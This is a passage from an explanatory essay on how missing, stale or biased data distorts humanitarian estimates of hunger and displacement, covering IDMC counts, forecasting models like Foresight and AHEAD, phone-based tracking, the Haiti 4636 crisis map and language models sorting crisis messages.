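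Data gaps created by an authority also affect models. The models that Busker and colleagues tested badly underestimated hunger in Tigray, although no official had interfered with them. Human analysts make the same kind of error. The IPC's guidance cites its failure to warn early enough about part of South Sudan in 2020, when analysts had not considered how organised violence affected food. Afterwards, the IPC could tell its analysts to consider how fighting cuts off food, but a model would also need relevant data, which may not exist for a closed area.

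Automation is most likely to hide pressure when it fills in missing data. Konyndyk noticed a problem because Somalia was grey on the map. If a nowcast had supplied a colour, he might have flown on without noticing that the analysts had stopped work. The IPC's Tigray report included a disclaimer about the government, and FEWS NET's alert gave the lowest population at which its finding held. A map that shows a single estimate leaves out both kinds of warning unless its developers add them.

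Automated forecasting systems could make political interference easier to see with fairly little extra work. A system can store the reason for each gap in the data, such as a refused permit, a lack of money or a withdrawn report, and show it next to the estimate. It can also run the same forecast with each side's population figure, so that readers see whether the dispute changes the food-insecurity phase. If independent organisations keep dated copies of the code and inputs, they can rerun a forecast after its publisher takes it down, which nobody can do with a committee's discussion. These features cannot recover interviews that an authority prevented, and an operator under pressure could remove them. Without them, an automated system would probably conceal political interference more often than it helped people resist it.

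## Old and partial counts of displaced people

Most displacement crises have only one figure for how many people are displaced, and it may be months or years old. People therefore don't argue over the number as they did over how many people were still in North Gaza. Aid agencies use such figures to decide how many shelters and rations a region needs, and forecasters train models on them.

### People and movements

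Displacement statistics count either people or movements. The first figure is the number of people who have fled and, on a given date, have not yet gone home or settled elsewhere. The second is the number of times people had to flee during a year. A woman who flees three times in a year and is still displaced at the end of it counts as one displaced person but three movements. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), part of the Norwegian Refugee Council, publishes both figures for people who flee within their own country.

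The number of displacement movements in a year can differ greatly from the number of people still displaced at the end of it. Iran had ten million movements in 2025, according to IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026), because most of Tehran's population left during Israeli attacks in June. IDMC counted none of them as still displaced at the end of the year. Colombia had only 394,000 conflict movements but 7.2 million displaced people, many of whom fled years or decades ago.

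A count of displaced people goes out of date whenever someone flees or goes home:

displaced people now = people at the last count + people who have newly fled − people who have since returned, settled, died or left the country

Suppose a team counted 12,000 displaced people in the two-zone district in March, all of them in the near zone. In October, fighting drives 15,000 people from the far zone into the near one. Shells then hit their camp, and 5,000 of them flee again. Of the people counted in March, 4,000 go home. In December the district has 12,000 + 15,000 − 4,000 = 23,000 displaced people. An agency that still uses the March figure will bring food for about half of them.

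Adding the 20,000 movements after March to the old count of 12,000 doesn't fix this. The sum, 32,000, counts 5,000 people twice and includes 4,000 who have left. An old total can mislead even if it is still correct. If 12,000 people had gone home and 12,000 others had fled, the total would still be 12,000, but the people would be in different places and might need different things.

### How long an old count lasts

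Several of the figures in IDMC's count for the end of 2025 were much older than that:

| Country | Last full count | People displaced by conflict, end of 2025 | Conflict movements in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | March 2025 | 465,000 | 339,000 |
| Ethiopia | August 2024 | 2,378,000 | 353,000 |
| Afghanistan | July 2023 | 4,355,000 | 168,000 |
| Burkina Faso | March 2023 | 2,063,000 | 316,000 |

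In Mozambique, the last count was in March, and fighting between September and November caused more than 235,000 further movements. IDMC warns that an estimate based on the March count is probably too low. For Ethiopia and Afghanistan, IDMC asked partners in each country whether the old estimates still held. That is better than reusing them unchecked, but neither country had a new count.

A figure carried forward in this way appears as a flat line on a chart. The line is flat only because counting has stopped, but a planner could take it to mean that few people are fleeing or that departures and returns are in balance.

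But if IDMC has no current data, no substitute such as the number of destroyed homes, and no confirmation from partners, it generally assumes that people who fled conflict have found a lasting solution within a year of the last reliable update. Without new data, the 12,000 in the example could therefore stay in the statistics or eventually fall to zero, depending on whether a partner confirms the old number.

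A telecommunications blackout made the estimates for Tehran hard to confirm, and IDMC assumed that everyone displaced had returned after the 12-day war. That is plausible for most of them, but if one in a hundred had no home to return to, the count leaves out 100,000 people.

### Why the world total fell

The number of people displaced within their own countries fell from 83.5 million at the end of 2024 to 82.2 million at the end of 2025, the first fall in a decade. IDMC attributes the fall largely to returns in Sudan, DR Congo and Syria, where the number of displaced people fell by 2.4 million, 1.9 million and 1.4 million respectively. The fall came mostly from places that still had data, whereas the hunger count fell that year mainly because countries dropped out of it.

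But returns can be a very poor sign of recovery. In eastern DR Congo, the armed group M23 dismantled or destroyed most displacement sites in North Kivu, and the number of displaced people in and around Goma fell by more than 97%. Many returnees found their homes destroyed or occupied. In the same year, DR Congo had 9.7 million movements caused by conflict, nearly twice as many as in 2024. A model that measured need by the number of displaced people would have shown a 31% improvement.

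IDMC lists DR Congo among the countries with reliable and current data. In the same report, it says that some nationwide assessments there were interrupted and that the total is the best available estimate rather than a comprehensive figure.

Data became scarcer in 2025 in 15% of the countries and territories IDMC monitors, three times the share in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the places with conflict displacement had no up-to-date figure at the end of the year, with 52% last updated earlier in 2025 and 21% before that. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN agency whose tracking teams supply much of the data, held fewer rounds of data collection in 19 of the 26 countries where it had worked in 2024, including 11 where it held none, partly because of funding cuts.

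Coverage is somewhat better when measured by people instead of countries. Sudan, Colombia, Syria and DR Congo, which IDMC names as having current data, together account for 26.6 million of the 68.6 million people displaced by conflict, or 39%. IDMC says lost data may explain part of the decrease in some places, but does not estimate how much.

### Five million people in Bangladesh

Conflict displacement fell by 7%, while the number of people displaced by disasters rose by 37%, to 13.6 million. That number rose even though disasters caused 35% fewer movements in 2025 than in 2024. Bangladesh, which has the most people displaced by disasters of any country, had only 105,000 such movements in 2025.

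The rise came mainly from a new survey. IOM (2025) published the first nationwide estimate for Bangladesh in December, after interviewing more than 29,000 local informants. It put the number of people displaced by disasters at 4,955,527, a figure that looks more precise than informants' estimates can be. About 63% of them had fled before April 2020. Only 581,532 had fled after April 2024, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Five million displaced inside Bangladesh, new survey finds* (2025).

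Before this survey, IDMC had to add up figures from the separate events it knew about. IDMC's *GRID 2019 Disasters Figure Analysis Bangladesh* gave a total of about 42,000 people displaced, mostly by riverbank erosion, and warned that this was probably an underestimate because nobody had collected national data over time.

Prothom Alo's *2.4m displaced in Bangladesh due to disasters* reported that IDMC had put the number of people displaced by disasters worldwide at 9.8 million at the end of 2024. About 4.4 million of the people in the new Bangladeshi estimate had already fled by April 2024. If none of them were in the earlier count, adding them would raise it to about 14.2 million, and the 37% rise would become a small fall. The actual change depends on how many of them were already counted.

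Because of the new survey, the total also hides most of the fall in conflict displacement. Conflict displacement fell by about five million, but disaster displacement rose by nearly four million, so the total fell by only 1.3 million. The rise consists largely of people who fled years ago.

Better counting makes a country look worse in other cases too. IDMC first estimated that violence in the Indian state of Manipur and its neighbours caused 66,000 displacements in 2023. It later raised the figure to 78,000 for Manipur alone, after district authorities registered people in relief camps. A model trained on both well-counted and badly counted countries could learn that registration systems cause displacement.

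### Population totals from an old census

Surveys often measure a share, such as the percentage of people who are displaced or hungry. To turn that share into a number of people, an analyst multiplies it by a population figure, which may come from a census taken before the crisis or even before many of the survey's respondents were born.

Flight makes this error worse. In the two-zone district, the near zone had 60,000 people before October and has 75,000 afterwards. If 45% of the newcomers are in Phase 3 or worse, like the people they left behind, the zone now has 16,350 people in need, or 21.8%. A survey team that measures 21.8% correctly but multiplies it by the old population will report 13,080 and miss 3,270 people, even though it could interview anyone in the zone.

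Ukraine's last census was in 2001. The government planned another for 2023 but postponed it indefinitely because of martial law. IOM's surveys of displaced people in Ukraine used official estimates built on the 2001 census until July 2023, when the UN Population Fund produced a new population total that allowed for people who had left. IOM staff describe this in *Forecasting displacement and solutions for decision-making in volatile contexts* (Krelinova, Loktieva and Jusselme, 2025).

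The official population was 41 million in January 2022, but about five million people had fled abroad by the end of that year, leaving about 36 million. If a survey finds that 16% of people in the country are displaced, that is 6.6 million people using the January figure, but 5.8 million using the reduced one.

The change in the population total can also look like a change in displacement. In January 2023, IOM estimated that 589,000 people, or 11% of all displaced people, planned to settle where they were. In September, the estimate was 675,000, or 18%. These figures imply that the number of displaced people fell from about 5.4 million to 3.7 million. Some did go home, but the population total also changed between the two estimates, and Krelinova and colleagues do not say how much of the fall came from that change.

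### Forecasting the official count

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, has used a forecasting system called Foresight since 2020. It predicts how many people from each country will be displaced one to three years ahead. The Council built it with IBM, using more than 120 indicators of conflict, food, the economy, governance and other conditions (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023, *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*).

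Foresight uses boosted trees, as WFP's hunger model does. It has a separate set of trees for each year ahead, so its forecast for next year can weight indicators differently from its forecast for the year after.

Many of the indicators are published late, so Foresight projects each one forward to the current year from its own past values. Suppose a country's conflict indicator has been close to 20 for a decade and the latest published value is two years old. The projection for this year will also be close to 20, even if a war began in the spring, and the forecast will start from that peacetime value.

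Foresight also lets analysts test scenarios, such as a 5% increase in conflict, using an elasticity: the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1% change in an indicator. With an elasticity of 0.4, a 5% increase in conflict raises the forecast by 2%. Data for Myanmar were too thin to give a reliable elasticity, so the developers used a pool of 25 countries with displacement. If displacement responds three times as strongly to conflict in Myanmar as in the pool, the true increase would be 6%, but analysts could not tell this from Myanmar's own data.

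In early tests on past data, the average forecast error for Afghanistan was 6.9% one year ahead and 7.6% by the third year. For Myanmar, it rose from 8.1% to 20.0% over the same period. With 3.6 million people now displaced by conflict inside Myanmar, a 20% error would be more than 700,000 people. The low error for Afghanistan is less impressive because Nair and colleagues found that a no-change forecast was also very competitive there. When an agency carries an old count forward unchanged, a no-change forecast matches it exactly.

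Aid agencies' projections are a more useful comparison. Humanitarian response plans, which agencies draw up together each year, often include an expected number of displaced people. Foresight was closer than the plans to the later official figure in nine of the 13 countries whose plans gave one.

*Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) reports results for 214 past forecasts by the Foresight model in 26 countries. The average error was 19% and the median 11%, so half of the forecasts were off by 11% or less and a smaller number were very wrong. For the 123 cases that also had a response plan, Foresight's average error was 19% and the plans' was 23%. Foresight's forecasts were too low 60% of the time, and about 70% of a slightly larger set of plans were also too low.

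The worst errors come when many people flee suddenly. Nair and colleagues found that Foresight would have missed the 2017 crisis in Myanmar, when nearly a million Rohingya fled. Experts did little better. Three weeks before the mass arrivals in Bangladesh, UNHCR rated its operation there at medium risk of an emergency. It then had to import supplies while people were crossing the border.

The range around a Foresight forecast may not cover such a surge. It runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so even a perfectly calibrated range would miss the real figure half the time. Nair and colleagues had too little data to check whether Foresight's range misses more or less often than that. They also point out that governments approve the official figures, often after opaque adjustments, so the error rates measure only how closely Foresight matches the published number.

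The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) uses 148 indicators from 18 sources. It predicts that 4.2 million more people will be displaced by the end of 2027, on top of 117.3 million worldwide, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026). The data stop at the end of 2025, so the forecast leaves out people fleeing this year's war in the Middle East. Newer data would have only partly fixed this, because the report covers 26 countries and Iran and Lebanon are not among them. By May, the head of the Norwegian Refugee Council was describing millions more displaced people in countries including Iran and Lebanon, in NRC's *Conflict and violence become the leading driver of internal displacements* (2026).

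The previous year's forecast seems to have been too high. Reuters' *Global displacement to rise by 6.7 million people* (2025) reported that it predicted 6.7 million more displaced people by the end of 2026, and Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* reported that 4.2 million of that increase was expected in 2025. News Central's *Global Displacement Set to Surge by 6.7 Million by 2026* put the world total at the time at 122.6 million, about five million more than the total the Council used a year later. The comparison is rough because the world totals include countries outside the model. The forecast also looks worse partly because an armed group emptied camps in DR Congo, and the returns that followed account for part of the drop.

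### A monthly model with missing months

A national forecast a year ahead is of little help in deciding where to send tents this spring. The Council therefore built a second model, AHEAD, which predicts displacement three to four months ahead in small areas of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger.

Local counts there come at irregular intervals. AHEAD treats the number of displaced people in each area and month as an unknown that changes with conflict, food insecurity, vegetation and other nearby conditions. When a month has no count, the model estimates one along with its other unknowns, using the counts before and after and the conditions in between.

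Kjærum and Madsen found too many identical monthly counts in a row, and suspect that in some months officials entered the previous figure again without measuring anything. They cannot be certain, since the true number can also stay the same. AHEAD allows for this with a hurdle model, which estimates separately whether the recorded number will change and by how much.

Suppose an area has 20,000 displaced people in January, 24,000 in February, 30,000 in March and 33,000 in April. Officials count in January and April and repeat the January figure in between. A correct prediction of 30,000 for March will appear 50% too high, while a no-change forecast will appear perfect. The record then jumps by 13,000 in April, although only 3,000 of those people arrived that month. A model trained on this record would link most of the increase to events in the wrong month.

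Kjærum and Madsen tested AHEAD on 45 provinces of Burkina Faso at seven past dates, training it each time only on earlier data. AHEAD's average error when forecasting four months ahead was 15%, compared with 21% for a forecast that assumed no change. Its error was 34% where displacement had risen most steeply, by more than about 35%.

They also tested a rule for acting early whenever AHEAD predicted an increase of at least 1,200 people. The rule was right 69% of the time. In 17% of cases the agency would have done nothing before a large increase, and in 14% it would have acted without one. Raising the threshold to 10,000 people made the rule right 90% of the time, and the agency would have acted in 12% of cases. But those two figures imply that increases of this size occurred in only 2–22% of cases, so an agency that never acted would have been right 78–98% of the time.

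The Council combines the forecast with local reports. In Akobo, South Sudan, it sends staff to assess needs when the forecast predicts an increase of at least 1,000 people, since an assessment costs little and is useful anyway. Staff move supplies only if local peace committees also report warning signs, such as cattle raids on the edge of town or young men disappearing from the market. A false alarm therefore wastes fewer resources, but the process gives less protection when the forecast misses a surge, because the forecast triggers the first step.

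### When a phone stops connecting

Analysts can use mobile phone records to estimate movement without waiting for a count. Phone operators record which mast each phone connects to. An analyst can compare the phones that connected in a town before an attack with those that connect there afterwards, find where the missing phones now connect, and scale the result to the whole population.

Suppose a town has 50,000 people, 30,000 of whom have a phone. After an attack, 12,000 of the phones turn up in other towns. That is 40% of the phones, so an analyst estimates that 40% of the population, or 20,000 people, have left. This assumes that people without phones behave like people with them, but the phone records would be the same if they didn't. People without phones might be too poor to pay for transport, and if only 10% of them got out, the true number is 14,000. It would be 28,000 if they lived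 in the part of town that was hit and 80% of them fled.

A mast failure causes a different error. Suppose nobody has left, but the attack cuts power to a mast that serves 12,000 phones. The phones disappear from the records just as they would if their owners had fled. An agency could then send its food to the next town while 50,000 people remain where they were, without power.

To avoid mistaking a mast failure for people leaving, the analyst can count only phones that reappear somewhere else. But this rule misses people who flee to places without a signal, run out of battery or buy a new SIM card across the border. Timing helps somewhat, since a mast that loses power drops all its phones at once, whereas people usually leave over hours or days. An operator's maintenance records can help too. Neither check is of much use in a national blackout like the one in Iran. Phone locations are likely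 to be missing not at random, because masts fail where the fighting is, which is also where most people have a reason to flee.

### Phone surveys in Ukraine

In Ukraine, IOM used phones in a simpler way. A week after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, interviewers began calling randomly generated mobile numbers to survey people. By mid-March, less than three weeks into the war, IOM had published an estimate of 6.5 million displaced people, along with where they came from and what they needed. It repeated the survey twice a month for the first three months. The estimates included people who had never registered with the government as displaced.

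IOM had also surveyed people in late January, before the invasion, and 13.6% said they might move elsewhere in Ukraine if the conflict escalated severely. That is about 5.6 million people in a population of 41 million, which was close to what happened. Foresight would have had little chance of coming as close, since nothing in Ukraine's past data resembled the invasion. People know things about their own plans that economic indicators don't contain, though one success doesn't show that they can usually predict their own flight.

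The survey was also useful after Russia began an intensive bombing campaign against Ukraine's energy system in October 2022. An analyst who had only phone mast records could have mistaken phones that went silent in blacked-out towns for people leaving. But 65% of the people IOM surveyed said they would stay even through a long and complete power cut.

Conditions in Ukraine were unusually good for this method. About 89% of adults had a mobile phone, and the network covered all government-controlled territory. Interviewers called unreachable numbers again, which helps with short power cuts but not with areas beyond the front line or places with badly damaged networks. Krelinova and colleagues warn that the survey probably understated how severe people's needs were.

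Krelinova and colleagues consider Chad, Ethiopia and Mozambique less suitable for phone surveys because fewer people there have phones. Two of the three countries also had no current count of displaced people at the end of 2025. The researchers are more hopeful about Afghanistan, where a phone survey could at least provide newer data than the July 2023 count.

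## Silence on crowdsourced crisis maps

A crowdsourced crisis map depends on the public to send in reports. In a phone survey, the agency chooses whom to call and knows how many people did not answer, but a crisis map has no list of people who could have reported. Someone who needs help but sends no report therefore looks the same on the map as someone who needs nothing.

The number of reports from an area depends on two things:

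expected reports = people in need × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the probability that a real need produces a report on the map. It combines several smaller probabilities, as two invented neighbourhoods show:

| | Hillside | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share with a working phone | 80% | 20% |
| Share of these who know the number to text | 50% | 25% |
| Share of these who send a text | 25% | 20% |
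| Share of texts that volunteers put on the map | 50% | 50% |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports on the map | 50 | 20 |

Harbour has four times as many people in need as Hillside, but a rescuer who follows the map would go to Hillside first. The map would rank the two correctly only if Harbour's reporting rate exceeded 1.25%.

Analysts could get the true numbers by dividing each count by its reporting rate, but they cannot work out that rate from the count alone. Twenty reports could come from 400 people at a rate of 5% or from 4,000 people at 0.5%. Analysts can sometimes estimate the rate from repeated reports of the same incident. Small areas can also stay blank by chance. If 200 people on a street need help and each has a 0.5% chance of producing a report, there is a 37% chance that the map shows no reports from that street.

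### The texts to 4636

The best-known crisis map began on 12 January 2010, when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 230,000 people in Haiti. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), international responders had a system for sharing information among themselves, but it could not combine and rank reports from outside. Ushahidi was an organisation whose mapping software Kenyans had first used to document violence after the 2007 election. On the evening of the earthquake, two of its members launched a public map of Haiti. Students at Tufts University near Boston began filling it with reports from radio, email and Facebook.

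A few days later, a coalition of more than a dozen organisations opened a free number, 4636, to which people in Haiti could text their location and needs. *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (Meier and Munro, 2010) describes the project, called Mission 4636. Most phone masts had survived, and radio stations publicised the number. The texts were mostly in Haitian Creole, which few responders could read, so more than 1,000 volunteers, mainly Haitians living abroad, translated them online, sorted them by type of need and placed them on a map. On average, responders had a translated message ten minutes after it arrived.

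Text messages do not include the sender's coordinates, so volunteers had to work out the location from the words. When one volunteer could not find Thomassin, another explained that Google's map had no street names there and gave coordinates from memory. A neighbourhood that no volunteer knew could therefore be missing from the crisis map even if its residents had sent texts.

The students near Boston picked out the most urgent translated messages and added them to Ushahidi's public map. By the end of March, the map had 3,596 reports, including some from other sources. Mission 4636 processed about 80,000 texts, so fewer than one in 20 reached the map. Many of the others were not urgent, but the map's reporting rate depended on both the students' choices and who had a phone. In Haiti, 83% of men had a mobile phone, compared with 67% of women.

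Reports on the map fell sharply after 23 January, but texts to 4636 peaked in the third week after the earthquake. In that week, the students processed 80% fewer reports than the week before, partly because volunteers had gradually left. A planner could have concluded from the map that needs were falling.

The number of texts is not a reliable measure of need either. Organisations also used 4636 to broadcast general advice, and each broadcast brought in hundreds of replies within minutes. Meier and Munro write that these replies outnumbered genuine reports by at least ten to one. On the first day, the replies delayed the translation of emergency messages by hours, and the volunteers took three days to discover the cause.

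### What responders used

According to Meier and Munro, the US Marine Corps was responding to emergency requests from the student team within two days of the number's launch. The US Coast Guard also used the map, and the head of FEMA, the US disaster agency, called it the most comprehensive and up-to-date one available. Meier and Munro both helped run the effort, so they had an interest in its reputation. The United States Institute of Peace also reports that responders used the map to decide how, when and where to send resources, though Meier gave comments to the report's writers.

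The texts seem to have helped more with aid deliveries than with pulling people from rubble. People in Diquini, a district with poor roads on the far side of the capital from the airport, texted that no aid had reached them. The World Food Programme then delivered food to about 2,500 people there. A single text can help in this way even if nobody knows the reporting rate, because responders only need to know that the request is real.

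Other aid workers were less impressed. According to TechChange, a training organisation, the humanitarian consultant Paul Currion considered the Haiti map a failure and argued that responders need better information rather than more of it. Munro replied on his blog, Jungle Light Speed, that Currion had relied on press reports and data from the public map, without contacting the people who ran Mission 4636 or responded to its messages. That is a fair objection to judging the whole project by the map, but it does not settle whether the map improved decisions about where to send help. Settling that would require knowing what the responders would have done without the map.

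Meier and Munro acknowledge that humanitarian organisations worried about the reliability of crowdsourced reports and preferred to use their own field staff. Researchers later compared messages on the map with their categories and found that volunteers had put half of them in the wrong main category.

### Did the texts locate damaged buildings?

In October 2010, iRevolutions' *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* drew a more ambitious conclusion from the same reports. Patrick Meier, who wrote the blog and directed crisis mapping at Ushahidi, announced that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found the reports could help predict where buildings had been damaged. If so, rescuers could have had an early damage map during the two months experts spent studying aerial photographs.

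*Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs* (Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann, 2012) later presented the full analysis, which covered an area of about nine by nine kilometres in Port-au-Prince. This area contained 1,645 of the map's reports and 161,281 buildings. Experts had rated 33,796 of these buildings, or 21%, as very heavily damaged or destroyed, using photographs taken six days after the earthquake. Their ratings matched ground surveys in only 61% of cases, or 73% when the researchers used just three broad grades.

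Corbane and colleagues asked whether reports and badly damaged buildings were closer together than two unrelated sets of points would be. Their measure is based on the average number of reports within a distance r of a damaged building. Dividing that number by the density of reports in the whole area gives K(r), which they convert to:

L(r) = √(K(r)/π) − r

If the two patterns are unrelated, K(r) is on average the area of the circle, πr², and L(r) is zero. For example, the study area has about 20 reports per square kilometre, so a circle with a radius of two kilometres should contain about 255 reports. If the average circle around a damaged building contained 380, L would be about 0.44 kilometres. To see how far L could differ from zero by chance, the researchers simulated unrelated patterns 1,000 times.

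Reports were more common than expected between about one and 3.5 kilometres from badly damaged buildings. The relation was not statistically significant below one kilometre. Corbane and colleagues suggest that people may have moved to safer places before texting, or that there were too few reports to detect a relation at short range. Either way, the result could at best direct a search to a part of the city, since a circle with a radius of one kilometre would contain about 1,300 badly damaged buildings if they were spread evenly.

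Reports also clustered around buildings with no visible damage, though less strongly. One would expect this if both reports and damaged buildings were common wherever there were many buildings.

The researchers then built a model that used the reports to map the damage. Each report within two kilometres of a place multiplies the expected density of badly damaged buildings there by 1.05. The predicted map looked similar to the real one, although its densities were much too low. But the researchers fitted the model to damage data from the same earthquake, which nobody would have in the first days of a new one. The model also failed a statistical check, because reports and damaged buildings were more closely related than it could reproduce. Corbane and colleagues thought a missing factor might be responsible, and left building density for later work.

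### The re-analysis

Benetech, a US non-profit whose statisticians studied human rights abuses, had already tested the role of building density. *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* (Ball, Klingner and Lum, 2011) reports an analysis by Kristian Lum. The Joint Research Centre's team had not given the exact boundaries of its study area, so Lum reconstructed them from landmarks on the published plots. Lum's dataset had 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings, close to the original numbers.

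After Lum controlled for the number of buildings in each place, damaged or not, the messages added little or no useful information about where the damaged buildings were. The remaining relationship was weakly negative, with slightly fewer damaged buildings where there were more messages. The post doesn't report its strength or margin of error, so it is better evidence that the messages added little than that more messages were associated with less damage.

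Four invented neighbourhoods show how a relation can reverse:

| Neighbourhood | Buildings | Damaged buildings | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense A | 10,000 | 3,000 | 40 |
| Dense B | 10,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Sparse C | 1,000 | 300 | 4 |
| Sparse D | 1,000 | 200 | 6 |

Across all four neighbourhoods, the correlation between the number of texts and the number of damaged buildings is 0.82, because dense neighbourhoods have more of both. But when two neighbourhoods have the same number of buildings, the one with more texts has less damage. Someone with a map of buildings who used the texts to choose between A and B would wrongly choose the less damaged one.

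Ball and colleagues also found badly damaged places that produced almost no messages, including Saint Antoine, east of the National Palace. They suggest that people may have left damaged areas before texting. Most messages were requests for food, water or medical help, not reports of damage. In the comments, Benetech's head, Jim Fruchterman, added that a phone mast could have failed in the worst-hit area, or fewer people there may have known the number to text.

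*Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (Ball, Klingner and Lum, 2011) warns that crowdsourced crisis maps would be much less reliable for violence. Nobody had tried to stop Haitians from texting about the earthquake, but an armed group that controls a town can confiscate phones, and its worst attacks may then produce the fewest reports.

### The replies

Meier answered in April 2011 with *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech*, published on iRevolutions. Its best argument is that a detailed map of buildings is often unavailable after a disaster, and that Haiti's had been slow and expensive to make. The Joint Research Centre's team had proposed using the reports only to help organise a detailed assessment.

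Ball and colleagues had argued that anyone with a pre-earthquake map would already know more about where damage was likely than they could learn from the texts. This is true, but it doesn't establish who had such a map. The Joint Research Centre's building counts came from the experts who studied the photographs after the earthquake. A rescuer without those counts could have used the texts as a rough guide to where the buildings were, though satellite images or residents might have provided the same information.

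Meier also objected that Lum's model was too simple because it did not account for how points are arranged in space, and wrote that a more elaborate "Tobit" analysis had found a positive relation. Lum replied that Tobit models are meant for continuous quantities, not counts of buildings. Meier referred further questions to the Joint Research Centre. In their paper, published the following year, Corbane and colleagues described Tobit as a non-spatial model and listed a comparison with it as future work.

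Neither side published an analysis that both controlled for building density and fully modelled the spatial pattern. Benetech's explanation is more convincing on the available evidence, because the reports also clustered around undamaged buildings. But the dispute was about damage, and people whose homes are intact can still run out of water. The texts may have been a poor guide to collapsed buildings but a better guide to water shortages, or a poor guide to both, and a survey of damaged buildings cannot show which.

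### Tweets about Hurricane Sandy

After Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in October 2012, Kryvasheyeu and colleagues studied Twitter messages from 50 US metropolitan areas (*Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity*, 2016). The closer an area was to the hurricane's path, the more its users tweeted about the storm. In the worst-hit states, tweets per person also correlated strongly with the cost of the damage per person.

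Measuring online activity and damage per person largely removes the problem Benetech identified in Haiti, because a place no longer scores highly just for having many inhabitants. The Sandy result is therefore stronger evidence that online activity can track damage, but measuring per person doesn't correct for differences in the reporting rate.

Crawford and Finn (2015), in *The limits of crisis data*, warn that social media and phone data leave out people who lack the devices or do not use the platforms. Shelton and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy*, found that tweets about the storm were unevenly distributed across places. They argue that a tweet's coordinates are too simple a guide to the place it concerns. Someone who has fled to a relative's flat, for example, may tweet from there about their flooded house.

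These findings are compatible if damage raises the number of tweets up to a point and then lowers it, as power fails and batteries run out. Here are three invented districts with 10,000 people each:

| People in need | Reporting rate | Reports | Reports per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 125 | 12.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 4.5 |

The worst-hit district appears to be the safest, even after dividing reports by population. The correlation between reports and damage can still be high across a region if most of its districts resemble the first two. That helps an insurer estimate the total cost, but a rescue team also needs to know which districts are exceptions. The data behind the table are missing not at random, because the districts with the greatest need are the least able to report it.

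### What language models add

Language models can now translate and sort messages that once needed a thousand volunteers, and they can keep running after volunteers would have tired or lost interest as news coverage faded. During the surges on 4636, translators had to skip messages that did not look urgent, so English-speaking responders never had the chance to reconsider them. A model could translate every message and put replies to a broadcast in a separate queue.

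Sorting accuracy is still a concern. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran et al., 2025) tested six language models on social media posts from real disasters. GPT-4o and GPT-4 performed best across different kinds of disaster and information. But most of the models did poorly on posts about floods, and the models struggled to recognise urgent requests and needs, the category that matters most to a rescuer. Examples of correctly sorted posts helped little, and typing errors could cause mistakes. Today's models are much stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people still type badly when they are frightened or their phone is about to die.

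Better sorting raises only the last of the probabilities that make up the reporting rate. In the first example, people in Hillside sent 100 texts and people in Harbour sent 40, and volunteers mapped half of each. A model that maps every text doubles the counts to 100 and 40, but Hillside still ranks first.

The model could also widen the gap. If people in Harbour write in a less common language, the model might correctly handle 60% of their texts and 95% of Hillside's. The map would show 24 reports from Harbour and 95 from Hillside, a ratio of about four to one instead of 2.5 to one. But if none of the volunteers spoke Harbour's language, even a mediocre model would be a great improvement. The developers would need to test each language separately, because an average over all messages mostly reflects performance in the most common languages.

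Local place names may be harder for a model than the language itself. A model can translate a text from Thomassin perfectly and still fail to locate Thomassin. If it guesses instead of requesting clarification, it may send rescuers to the wrong street, and the map will not show that the location is uncertain.

Test scores can also give a false impression of coverage. If a model correctly identifies 90% of urgent messages, it finds 36 of Harbour's 40. Those 36 messages come from less than 1% of the 4,000 people there who need help. A test could count the four missed messages as errors, but not the 3,960 people who sent nothing.

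If a rescuer gives a language model only the messages and asks which neighbourhood needs help most, the model will probably name Hillside. If the rescuer also supplies population figures and a list of failed phone masts, the model could instead identify Harbour as a place with many residents, few working phones and hardly any messages. The rescuer still would not know whether 400 or 4,000 people there need help, but would have a reason to send someone to look.

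## How decisions and data gaps feed each other

A rescuer might visit Harbour because so few messages come from it, but missing data more often lowers a place's priority. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes tools that compare regions using data on conflict, displacement, food and the environment. In several instances, the regions with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, and the tools sometimes rated their risk lower than conditions on the ground suggested. Utkar works for Omdena, which builds such tools, and gives no figures. If an agency sends fewer staff to a region because its risk looks low, the next year's data from that region will be even sparser.

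### From a gap to a decision

A small choice by the developer can determine how software handles an empty input. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a language model that uses official US alerts to advise people on dangerous weather. With a neutral prompt, the model reported some level of danger in 87.5% of the cases where it should have reported none. Adding one sentence about how to treat an empty alert feed cut this to 31.3%, or 10 cases out of 32. Such a sentence helps as long as an empty feed means good weather. If the feed has broken down, the same sentence could lead the model to reassure people in the path of a storm, so the software needs to distinguish "no alerts" from "no contact with the alert service".

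Reporting an estimate as a single number can also hide a data gap. Suppose a survey finds that 18% of people in one district are in Phase 3 or worse, plus or minus one percentage point. Nobody has surveyed the neighboring district, but a nowcast puts its figure at 17%. That figure is a weighted average of two possibilities: a 60% chance that the road is open and 11% of people are in Phase 3 or worse, and a 40% chance that the road is closed and 26% are. On a map, both districts are just below the Phase 3 threshold. A planner with one spare survey team might send it to the first district, where it would almost certainly repeat the earlier finding, even though it would have a 40% chance of discovering a crisis in the second.

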